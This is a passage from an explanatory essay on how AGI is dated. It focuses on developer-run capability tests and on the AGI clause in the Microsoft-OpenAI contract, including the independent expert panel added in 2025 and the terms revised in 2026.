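A history of AI that used these dates would place capabilities too early. Someone could cite May 2025 as the month when AI became able to help people build weapons of mass destruction, although Anthropic explicitly declined to say so. Further tests can also cancel such a date, which does not normally happen to a recorded first demonstration. The developer runs most of the tests and makes the decision, so two companies might give equally capable models different dates.

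### An AGI clause in a contract

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a date for a different reason. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. This limit was meant to keep a technology as consequential as AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived.

But it also gave OpenAI a financial interest in an earlier date. News organisations reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. If that obligation ended at AGI, then on revenue of $20 billion a year, dating AGI a year earlier would have been worth $4 billion to OpenAI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI, which required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits more easily than general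 intelligence, but a less capable system might meet the test before a more capable one that sold less.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Revenue sharing would continue until then. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

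The panel reduced the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI for its own benefit, but AGI was still hard to define. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who agree that AGI means matching humans at most tasks can still dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. A panel could vote on those questions, but its members would need some standard of their own.

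Under this rule, the date depends on when OpenAI chooses to declare AGI. The panel would have nothing to judge until then, so the lack of a ruling would not be evidence that AGI had not arrived. OpenAI might also delay a declaration that would attract regulators' attention or alarm customers. The legal consequences would follow from the panel's decision, whereas Metaculus can date a system earlier than its judges' approval. A historian who used the contract's date could therefore place AGI well after the system that achieved it.

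Microsoft and OpenAI had tied commercial terms to AGI for nearly seven years when they changed those terms again in April 2026, before OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of when AGI arrives or what other technical progress OpenAI makes.
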